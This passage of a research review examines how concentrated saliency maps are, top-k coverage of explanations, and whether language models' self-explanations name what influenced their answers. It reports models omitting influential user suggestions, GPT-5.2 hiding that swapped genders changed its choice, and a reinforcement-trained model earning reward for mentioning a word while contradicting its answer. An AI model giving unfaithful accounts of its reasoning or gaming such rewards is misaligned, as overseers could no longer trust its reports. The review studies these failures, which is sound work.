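|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.15 and eight of 0.0375 | 70% | 1.60 | 0.54 |
| Five of 0.20 and five of 0 | 40% | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| The invented review | 43% | 2.07 | 0.38 |
| Ten of 0.10 | 20% | 2.30 | 0 |

Two words can cover at most 70% of the most concentrated map and 20% of the map with ten equal shares. The other two maps show that entropy and the Gini index don't determine the best possible coverage. The map with five equal shares has almost the same entropy as the one with a dominant token, but its best two words cover 30 points less. The review's map has higher entropy than the map with five equal shares, yet its best two words cover slightly more. Both indices summarise the whole map, whereas the best possible coverage of a short explanation depends only on the largest shares.

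The maximum entropy rises with the number of tokens, so researchers often adjust for length. Saifullah and colleagues rescale entropy to run from 0 to 1 so that documents of different sizes can be compared, but this hides differences in coverage. When all tokens have equal shares, the rescaled entropy is 1 whether the text has 10 tokens or 80, yet two tokens cover 20% of the shorter text and only 2.5% of the longer one. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) instead calculates entropy from a fixed number of top scores when it compares several types of explanation of the same input.

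Concentration also depends on the explainer. A LIME map limited to five words can't have an entropy above ln 5, or 1.61 nats, however long the text is. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, one explainer gives all the credit to the first of two features and another gives it all to the second. Each map has an entropy of 0, but their average has the highest entropy possible for two features, 0.69 nats. Naming one feature can cover all of an original map but only half of the average. Averaging is a common way to reduce noise, so a more reliable map can have a lower coverage ceiling. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose ways to combine maps without raising the entropy.

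A concentrated map isn't necessarily faithful. Both the accurate and the wrong map of the invented beer review were concentrated. Dembinsky and colleagues accordingly list conciseness, which they call parsimony, separately from fidelity to the model. Entropy can't distinguish faithful maps from unfaithful ones because it uses only the scores. Saifullah and colleagues also report effective complexity, the smallest number of top-ranked features that is enough to influence the output. Unlike entropy, this measure involves the model.

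### Longer texts

In a long text, the attribution is usually divided among more tokens. Explainers also tend to agree less about which of its words matter, as Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) found with the text classifiers of that time in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*. They trained two linear models, an ensemble of decision trees, an LSTM (an older type of neural network) and BERT. The models classified Yelp reviews and single sentences by sentiment, and TripAdvisor reviews as genuine or fake.

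Lai and colleagues scored the words of each text with LIME, with SHAP and with the model's built-in weights, such as BERT's attention weights. They calculated the Jaccard overlap between the top-ranked words from different methods or models, using up to ten words for the reviews and up to five for the sentences. The overlap was usually smaller in longer texts, although LIME and SHAP were sometimes exceptions. This relationship between length and overlap became stronger as they included more top-ranked words.

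Chance probably accounts for part of the lower overlap in longer texts. Two random selections of ten words share five words on average if the text has 20 different words, but fewer than one if it has 160. Lai and colleagues compared the average overlap with a random baseline, but they used the raw overlap to calculate its correlation with length. Even so, a coverage figure for a long text is less likely to hold for a different explainer, whether because the explainers disagree more or because they match less often by chance.

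Lai and colleagues also tested the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Overlap was larger in texts with a more varied vocabulary, although they had expected these texts to be more complex and to have less overlap. Long texts repeat more words, so the ratio falls as length rises, with correlations of −0.59 to −0.92 in the three datasets. They concluded that the ratio captured no complexity beyond length.

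Determiners such as "the" made up a smaller share of the words with high built-in weights than of the whole text. The mix of word classes in LIME and SHAP lists was generally closer to that of the text. An explanation that leaves out determiners may therefore lose less coverage when the map comes from built-in weights than when it comes from LIME or SHAP.

Lai and colleagues also report entropy, but they use it to measure how varied the important words are across a whole dataset. If a model relied on one word per review, and a different word each time, its entropy would be high by their measure and 0 within each map.

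### Separating the map from the choice of words

We can judge an explanation separately from the map it describes by dividing its coverage by the highest coverage possible with the same number of words. Suppose an explanation of the most concentrated map in the table names the top token and one of the eight minor ones. It covers 59% of the attribution, which is 84% of the possible 70%. A two-word explanation of the map with ten equal shares covers only 20%, but that is 100% of the possible coverage.

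The same idea splits the uncovered attribution into two parts. With *C*\*<sub>*m*</sub> for the best coverage with *m* words,

$$1 - \text{Coverage} = \big(1 - C^*_m\big) + \big(C^*_m - \text{Coverage}\big)$$

The first bracket is the attribution that no explanation of this length could have covered, and the second is the attribution lost by not choosing the best words. For the concentrated map, 30 of the 41 missing percentage points were unavoidable at this length, and the other 11 were lost by choosing the minor token. For the equal map, all 80 missing points were unavoidable.

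Leaving out function words can also lower an explanation's coverage. In the invented review, "masterpiece" and "worked" have a Cov<sub>+</sub> of 27%, the highest possible for two content words, while the best two words of any class reach 50%. So of the 73 missing points, 50 are due to the two-word limit, 23 to naming only content words, and none to the choice among content words. Averaging these three losses over a dataset would show how much of a verbalizer's low coverage comes from leaving out function words.

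The ratio is less useful on evenly spread maps, where every choice of words gets a perfect score. A verbalizer that picked two tokens at random would get 100% on the equal map but an average of only 29% on the concentrated one. Reports of the average ratio should therefore include the average ceiling, or leave out maps on which random words do almost as well as the best ones.

### Is high coverage a sign of a simple map?

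Feldhus and colleagues used coverage to identify saliency maps that are easy to explain. They took the texts whose template verbalization had above-average coverage and checked how often people guessed BERT's label. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

| Format | Reviews, all | Reviews, above-average coverage | News, all | News, above-average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.75 | 94.38 | 79.83 | 85.31 |
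| Extracted words | 85.94 | 89.45 | – | – |
| Template | 87.50 | 92.19 | 79.50 | 84.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.06 | 96.09 | 77.60 | 81.13 |

Accuracy was higher in every format, including heatmaps. A heatmap shows the score of every token, so the higher accuracy there can't come from mentioning more of the important ones. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that high template coverage is a proxy for low complexity of the map, because one or a few very salient tokens make an explanation easy to decipher in most formats.

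Participants who saw extracted words instead of heatmaps also did 3.5 points better on the texts with high coverage, almost the same gain as with heatmaps. A separately trained model chose those words without using the Integrated Gradients map, so at least part of the improvement probably comes from the texts or from BERT's predictions. For example, a review with one unmistakable word of praise could produce a concentrated map and also be easy to classify without any map.

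The gains could also arise if the high-coverage subset contains a smaller share of wrong predictions. BERT misclassified 25% of the reviews in the full set, and people who saw heatmaps guessed its label only 74% of the time on those. Given their overall accuracy, they must have guessed it about 96% of the time on the rest. If only 8% of the predictions in the high-coverage subset were wrong, accuracy with heatmaps would rise to 94.38% without any heatmap becoming easier to understand. The corresponding shares of wrong predictions are 10% for templates, 9% for GPT-3.5 and 15% for extracted words. For news, the share would have to fall from 47% to between 16% and 32%, depending on the format.

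Feldhus and colleagues don't report how many of BERT's predictions were wrong in the high-coverage subset. Errors are plausibly rarer there, because conflicting evidence in a text may lead a classifier to make more mistakes and could also lower coverage by spreading the attribution over more tokens. Comparing high and low coverage separately among correct and wrong predictions would show whether any gain remains.

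The participants' ratings suggest that coverage may also have helped directly. On the high-coverage reviews, the average helpfulness rating rose by 0.45 points for templates and 0.25 for heatmaps. On news, it rose by 0.33 for templates and 0.15 for heatmaps. Easier texts alone wouldn't obviously explain why templates gained more. But these differences are small on a seven-point scale, and Feldhus and colleagues don't test them for significance.

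Because of the 15% minimum for Cov<sub>+</sub>, the comparison is between fairly concentrated maps and even more concentrated ones. It doesn't test how people cope with a map that has no prominent tokens, so the true effect of concentration could be larger than these figures suggest.

Template coverage is an imprecise measure of concentration because it also rises with the number of words quoted. Seven words cover 70% of the map with ten equal shares, which is as much as the best two words cover in the most concentrated map. Splitting the texts by the best coverage reachable with a fixed number of words would avoid this problem, and would also avoid mistaking a poor choice of words for a complex map.

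Even an accurate measure of the map's simplicity wouldn't measure the simplicity of the text. A review that praises "a wonderful cast, a clever script and a moving end" is easy to understand, but its map is less simple if the classifier relies on "wonderful", "clever" and "moving". A difficult argument about religion can have a very simple map if the classifier relies on the word "Posting". Feldhus and colleagues' claim is only about the map, so it doesn't support using coverage to rank texts by difficulty.

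### Do people understand concentrated maps better?

Researchers usually justify low entropy by saying that people can process only a limited amount of information. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, which became a chapter of Sun's thesis, adds that even the tokens in a short top-ranked list should have clearly different scores. This is an assumption about readers, and Sun tested simulatability with language models instead of people. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cautions that entropy is easy to calculate but may not match how people think of complexity.

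One difference is that entropy ignores signs. A map with scores of 0.50 and −0.50 for two tokens and 0 for the rest has low entropy, but a reader can't tell from it which label the model chose. A map with ten small positive scores has high entropy, but the chosen label is obvious.

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output from tabular data with five attributes. When the students saw signed scores shown as bars, they roughly added up the evidence for each label. They often looked only at the largest bars and turned to the smaller ones when the evidence was nearly balanced. This supports the idea that a few dominant scores make a model's output easier to predict, as long as they don't cancel each other out.

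Bin Rawshan and colleagues then built simulated users, fitted to the answers of 335 people, and varied the number of attributes from one to nine. On data about wine quality, more attributes made the simulated users less accurate when they had no explanation but more accurate when they had signed scores. The second result is weak evidence about information overload, because simulated users with signed scores add them all, and adding nine is as easy for them as adding one. Bin Rawshan and colleagues present these simulations as a source of hypotheses to test on people. Adding the scores for a film review of 80 tokens would also be much harder for a person than adding nine.

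Evidence from images is mixed. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), people studied a classifier's decisions with heatmaps from one of six methods, then predicted its decisions on new images without heatmaps. The paper measured a heatmap's complexity by its size as a compressed JPEG file. The method with the simplest heatmaps helped people most when the classifier was telling huskies from wolves. For images of leaves, the relationship between simplicity and helpfulness was inconclusive, and for a difficult pair of fox species, none of the methods helped.

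Comparisons of this kind can't isolate the effect of complexity, because two methods that differ in complexity may also differ in how accurately they describe the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* and avoid it by constructing the explanations themselves. They showed 200 people graphs of artificial time-series data, with highlighting that overlapped the region that determined a simulated classifier's decision by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did well.

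In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for a system that identifies fake reviews, most participants disliked word highlighting and asked for fewer highlighted words, less visual noise and notes on why particular words mattered. But people can prefer a sparse heatmap even if it doesn't help them predict the model's behavior any better.

The method of Baer and colleagues could test concentration directly. Researchers could build two text classifiers that give the same labels to the same reviews, one relying mainly on a single word and the other relying equally on many words. Each participant would see correct heatmaps for one classifier and predict its output on altered reviews. Since the texts, the labels and the correctness of the heatmaps would be the same, a difference in participants' accuracy would have to come from how each classifier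 spreads its reliance across words.

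## Do language models name the tokens behind their own answers?

A language model that explains its own answer has no saliency map to describe. GPT-3.5 had BERT's scores in its prompt, but a model that has just classified an article as "Business" has only the article, its answer and whatever information its own processing provides. If its explanation leaves out a token, the reason can't be that it ignored a score in its prompt. Measuring coverage also requires a ranking of the tokens from another source. Researchers have used a second, simpler model, an attribution method applied to the language model itself, and experiments that change the input to see whether the answer changes.

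### Coverage measured against a simpler model

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) measured something close to top-k coverage. DeepSeek-R1 classified 25,000 IMDb reviews, 7,458 AG News articles and 70,000 short descriptions from WikiOntology, whose categories include "Album" and "Company". It also explained each answer. Its accuracy was 96.5% on IMDb, 84.7% on AG News and 96.9% on WikiOntology.

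The ranking came from linear classifiers trained for the same tasks, which give every word and two-word phrase a fixed weight for each class. Patil multiplied this weight by the term's TF-IDF value, which is high for terms that are frequent in the text but rare in the collection. Terms with a positive product are supporting features, and those with a negative product are contradicting features. Patil then calculated coverage separately for the top *k* features of each kind, in the same way as top-*k* coverage.

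The table shows results for *k* = 5 with logistic regression, one of two kinds of linear classifier Patil used. The other kind produced the same pattern.

| Dataset | Supporting, right answers | Supporting, wrong answers | Contradicting, right answers | Contradicting, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| AG News | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| IMDb | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

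When DeepSeek-R1 classified a news article correctly, its explanation mentioned on average between two and three of the five top supporting features, compared with between one and two for film reviews. Patil suggests that sentiment is spread over more words than topic is, which would fit the lower coverage of evenly spread maps. Without a chance level, we can't tell how many matches came from long explanations of short articles.

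These figures don't cover function words, because Patil removed stop words before training the classifiers. Whether DeepSeek-R1 mentioned a word like "but" therefore had no effect on its coverage. We can't compare the 53% with coverage of a map that includes function words.

Patil concludes that explanations of wrong answers more often name misleading words, but perfectly faithful explanations could produce the same pattern. The features were ranked for the class that the linear classifier predicted, which could differ from DeepSeek-R1's answer. Suppose the classifier correctly files an article under "Business", while DeepSeek-R1 chooses "World" and names "minister" and "treaty" as its reasons. Both words may well count against "Business", so they would raise the coverage of contradicting features even if DeepSeek-R1 relied on exactly those words.

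Patil also tested whether the classifier's features affect DeepSeek-R1's answers by removing them from the news articles. Removing the supporting features hardly changed accuracy, which was about 0.847 on the unedited articles and 0.8475 after removal. Accuracy was 0.8537 when features of the same kind were removed at random. Compared with random removal, removing the supporting features made 276 right answers wrong and 230 wrong answers right, a net loss of 46. Removing the contradicting features had a clearer effect, raising accuracy to 0.8768, so DeepSeek-R1 does respond to some of the words the classifier uses.

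The articles may contain enough other evidence to make up for the missing features, or DeepSeek-R1 may never have relied on them much. Either way, 53% coverage doesn't show that the model named half of what it relied on. Patil likewise describes the measure as agreement with an external baseline, not faithfulness.

### Attribution scores for the answer and the explanation

Admoni and colleagues compared self-explanations with the model's own attributions by calculating two saliency maps for each question. One map shows how much each input token raised the probability of the answer, and the other shows how much it raised the probability of the explanation the model then wrote. They compared the token rankings from the two maps using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

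This doesn't measure coverage, because the correlation can be high even if the explanation names none of the tokens that mattered. A model could rely heavily on "not" when it writes "unreliable", and the second map would give "not" a high score although the word never appears in the explanation. The method can therefore detect when a model uses a function word that word matching would miss.

For Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the average correlation with LIME was 0.18. Admoni and colleagues sampled five explanations per answer, and the average ranged from 0.05 for the worst of the five to 0.32 for the best. The correlation was almost the same for right answers (0.186) as for wrong ones (0.182), which is another reason to doubt that the difference Patil found reflects what the model relied on.

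With a variant of Integrated Gradients, the average was much higher, at 0.42. The two explainers ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would give the same figures, though Admoni and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on entity resolution, which means deciding whether two database records, such as one for a Nikon D850 and one for a Nikon D750, describe the same thing. The models scored how much they relied on the words or fields in each pair of records, and also proposed an edit that would reverse their decision. If the scores were accurate, the words a model changed should be among those it scored highest. The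 average overlap for words was between 0.00 and 0.05, depending on the model and the prompt. For whole fields, such as the product name, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.45.

The scores also depended on the prompt. Teofili and colleagues used a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt with ten solved examples. Kendall's tau between the rankings from different prompts was around 0.6 for ChatGPT-5 and often between 0 and 0.5 for the other two models. Conventional explainers, which rerun the model on many edited records, were significantly more reliable but required far more computation.

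Models are rarely asked to score dozens of words, and a model that does this badly might still be able to name its two main reasons. Teofili and colleagues also used the scores as a shortlist. When they restricted the conventional explainers to the words or fields that the models had scored highly, the explanations were about as good as those from a full search and took as little as a tenth of the computation.

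### Inserting a word

Researchers can avoid attribution scores by adding a word to the input, checking whether the answer changes, and then checking whether the new explanation mentions the word. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 models this way. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B was asked whether a teacher telling her students to be quiet was "trying to have her class enjoy a field trip". It answered with certainty that the text left this open. When "exultantly" was added before "enjoy", the model's answer changed to "contradiction" with a probability of 97%, and its explanation mentioned the added word.

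In another example, a text described a man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building. Qwen initially answered that it was unclear whether the man was outdoors (99.8%). After the word "greyish" was added before "building", it answered that he was outdoors (93.8%). The explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

The simplest score is the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention. Like top-k coverage, it reaches 100% if the explanation repeats the whole input. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose the phi-CCT, which also takes into account the insertions that changed nothing. It is the correlation between influence (did the answer change?) and mention (does the explanation contain the word?). Since both are yes-or-no values, it can be written as

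$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

The first subscript is 1 if the inserted word was influential and the second is 1 if the explanation mentioned it, so *n*<sub>10</sub> is the number of influential words the explanations left out. The score is 1 if the explanations mention all the influential words and no others, and about 0 if the mentions are unrelated to influence.

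For example, suppose 50 of 100 insertions are influential, and a model mentions 40 of those 50 and 10 of the others. Its phi-CCT is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10)/2,500, or 0.60. Now suppose only 20 of 1,000 insertions are influential, and the model still mentions 80% of the influential ones and 20% of the others. The score falls to 0.21, because most of the insertions it mentions are now not influential.

Inserting random words rarely changes a model's answer. In one of the datasets, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer. When changes are this rare, the phi-CCT gives higher scores to short explanations, because they mention few of the words that had no effect. Siegel and colleagues add a second measure that combines results from explanations of several lengths. Larger models did better on it than smaller ones from the same family.

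*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a similar trend when models explained an answer by editing the input to reverse that answer. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point increase in the share of edits that worked. The more faithful explanations also overlapped more with human rationales. Annotators mostly mark content words, so perhaps larger models rely more on the words that people consider important. Alternatively, changing a content word could be an easier way to reverse an answer.

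Siegel and colleagues inserted only adjectives and adverbs, so their insertion test hasn't shown whether models name influential function words. Testing function words would require stricter matching, because their program counts an inserted word as mentioned even when it appears inside another word, and would find "a" in nearly every explanation.

Even then, the test would check only whether the word appears. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of the correlation, acknowledges that an illogical explanation can score well if it includes the right words.

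### The objection that these tests don't suit language models

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations. They note that a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, that trivial changes such as a missing comma can affect its answer, and that it may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, a model may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one has been removed.

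Researchers can deal with the first problem by repeating each test or by making the model always choose its most probable output, as Siegel and colleagues did. The second is more serious, because if any small edit would have changed Qwen's answer, "greyish" was not much of a reason for it. Researchers could check this by inserting several other words in the same place to see whether they also change the answer. But if a particular comma reliably changes an answer, the answer depends on that comma, and an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete, even if readers would find the comma uninteresting.

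The third problem is often a flaw in the explanation rather than the test. If a model gives certain words as its reasons but its answer never depends on them, the explanation is wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves note. The test is less conclusive when other words in the text provide the same evidence.

They would like researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people make decisions. But they write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so they still need a way to test faithfulness.

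### Training models to name what influenced them

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained two models based on Llama 2 to name the single most important word in a text. The training target was the word with the highest score under a form of leave-one-out that hides words instead of deleting them. After training, they hid the word that the model named and checked whether the model's answer changed. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it did.

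| Dataset | 7B model, before | 7B model, after | 13B model, before | 13B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 12.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| SNLI | 19.9 | 45.7 | 17.7 | 29.9 |
| AG News | 24.8 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 28.1 |

The results improved in five of the six cases. They look low partly because hiding one word often isn't enough to change an answer. In a sample of 1,000 tweets from the training data, hiding the target word changed the smaller model's answer only 34.2% of the time, so the model's 30.0% after training is probably close to the best a one-word explanation can achieve.

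This method treats all words equally, so it could teach a model to name "not" when hiding "not" has the largest effect. Doi and colleagues break down their main results by task, model size and style of explanation, so those results don't show whether this happened. A count of the function words in the targets and in the trained models' answers would be easy to add.

Admoni and colleagues trained models to prefer the explanation whose attributions best matched the answer's over the one whose attributions matched worst. For Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, this raised the average correlation between the explanation's and answer's attributions from 0.182 to 0.206. Training the model only to imitate the best explanations lowered the correlation to 0.107. The improvements mostly didn't carry over from one attribution method to another, so a model trained with LIME may have learned to score better under LIME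 without explaining itself more faithfully.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) turned the insertion test into a reward for reinforcement learning. The model earned the reward by mentioning an influential insertion or leaving out a harmless one. The insertion was either a random word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The datasets contained equal numbers of influential and harmless insertions, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would earn the reward only half the time. The table shows the phi-CCT on held-out examples from the training datasets and on two new datasets.

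| Model and insertion | Before training | After training | After training, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B, random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B, opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

For random words, the improvement almost disappeared on the new datasets, where Qwen scored 0.07 before training and 0.09 after it. Opinions transferred better, perhaps because they came from a short list of easily recognised set phrases. The results for random words are the relevant ones for whether models name individual tokens, and they give little reason to think that the models learned a general skill.

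Cheah and colleagues also note that some of the improvement may have come from changes in the model's answers and not from better explanations. Before training, they labeled which insertions were influential, and they didn't update these labels as the model changed.

In one of their examples, a character called Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the model has to predict what he will want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one of the options changed the model's answer to say that Remy needs to make sure the directions are accurate. After training, the model explained that Remy would continue "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the answer and doesn't say that "tutorially" affected it, but the model got the full reward for including the word.

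Recognising an influence and mentioning it also seem to be different skills. Cheah and colleagues trained other copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The copies became fairly good at this for the kinds of text they were trained on, but still failed to mention the influential words in their explanations.

The words inserted in this study were also adverbs and adjectives. One rule added "the", but only together with an adjective.

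### Crediting a suggestion from the user

Models also leave out influences that are much easier to describe than a function word. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), who did not run the beer-review experiments, tested eleven leading models on factual questions in which the user suggested an answer. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer after seeing it, but at most once in four attempts without it. They prompted the models to end with a line naming any information their answer depended on.

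Nine of the eleven models credited influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of cases, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of those that had made no difference. A suggestion is a complete statement that a model could credit in a few words, so the models can't have left suggestions out for being awkward to explain, as function words may be.

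Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller models on their own responses, correcting only the final line to match whether the information had been influential. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of other suggestions that it doesn't credit. Random guessing scores 0.50. Training raised the models' scores from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90.

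The effect of training depended heavily on where the models learned to acknowledge the influence. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge it in its written reasoning, balanced accuracy was 0.74 there but still 0.50 in the final answer, the part a user sees. The training examples also had to be varied, because the same model got worse at crediting the output of software tools (from 0.72 to 0.53) after training on user suggestions alone.

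### Do self-explanations help to predict a model's answers?

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from a test of simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of people, such as a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction with an explanation. Five other language models then had to guess how the first model would answer for a similar person, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible:

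$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, they correct a net 6 of every 20 wrong guesses, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, and their explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas (6%) and most useful for predicting diabetes (43%).

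An explanation could also help just because it is sensible, without revealing anything specific to the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones written by a different model that had given the same answer. Most of the benefit remained, but the models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher, even when the other model was stronger. This small difference suggests that a model's own explanation contains some information that another model couldn't get from the question and the answer.

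Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five guessing models to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The explanation left out the influence of "men" and "women". These are content words, so the words that models leave out are not always hard to explain.

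Mayne and colleagues tested whether models reveal which facts they use, not which tokens. Most function words in the study's descriptions come from fixed templates, so they are the same for every person and can't explain why the answers differ. An exception is "not" in sentences such as "did not receive radiation therapy", where it changes the fact.
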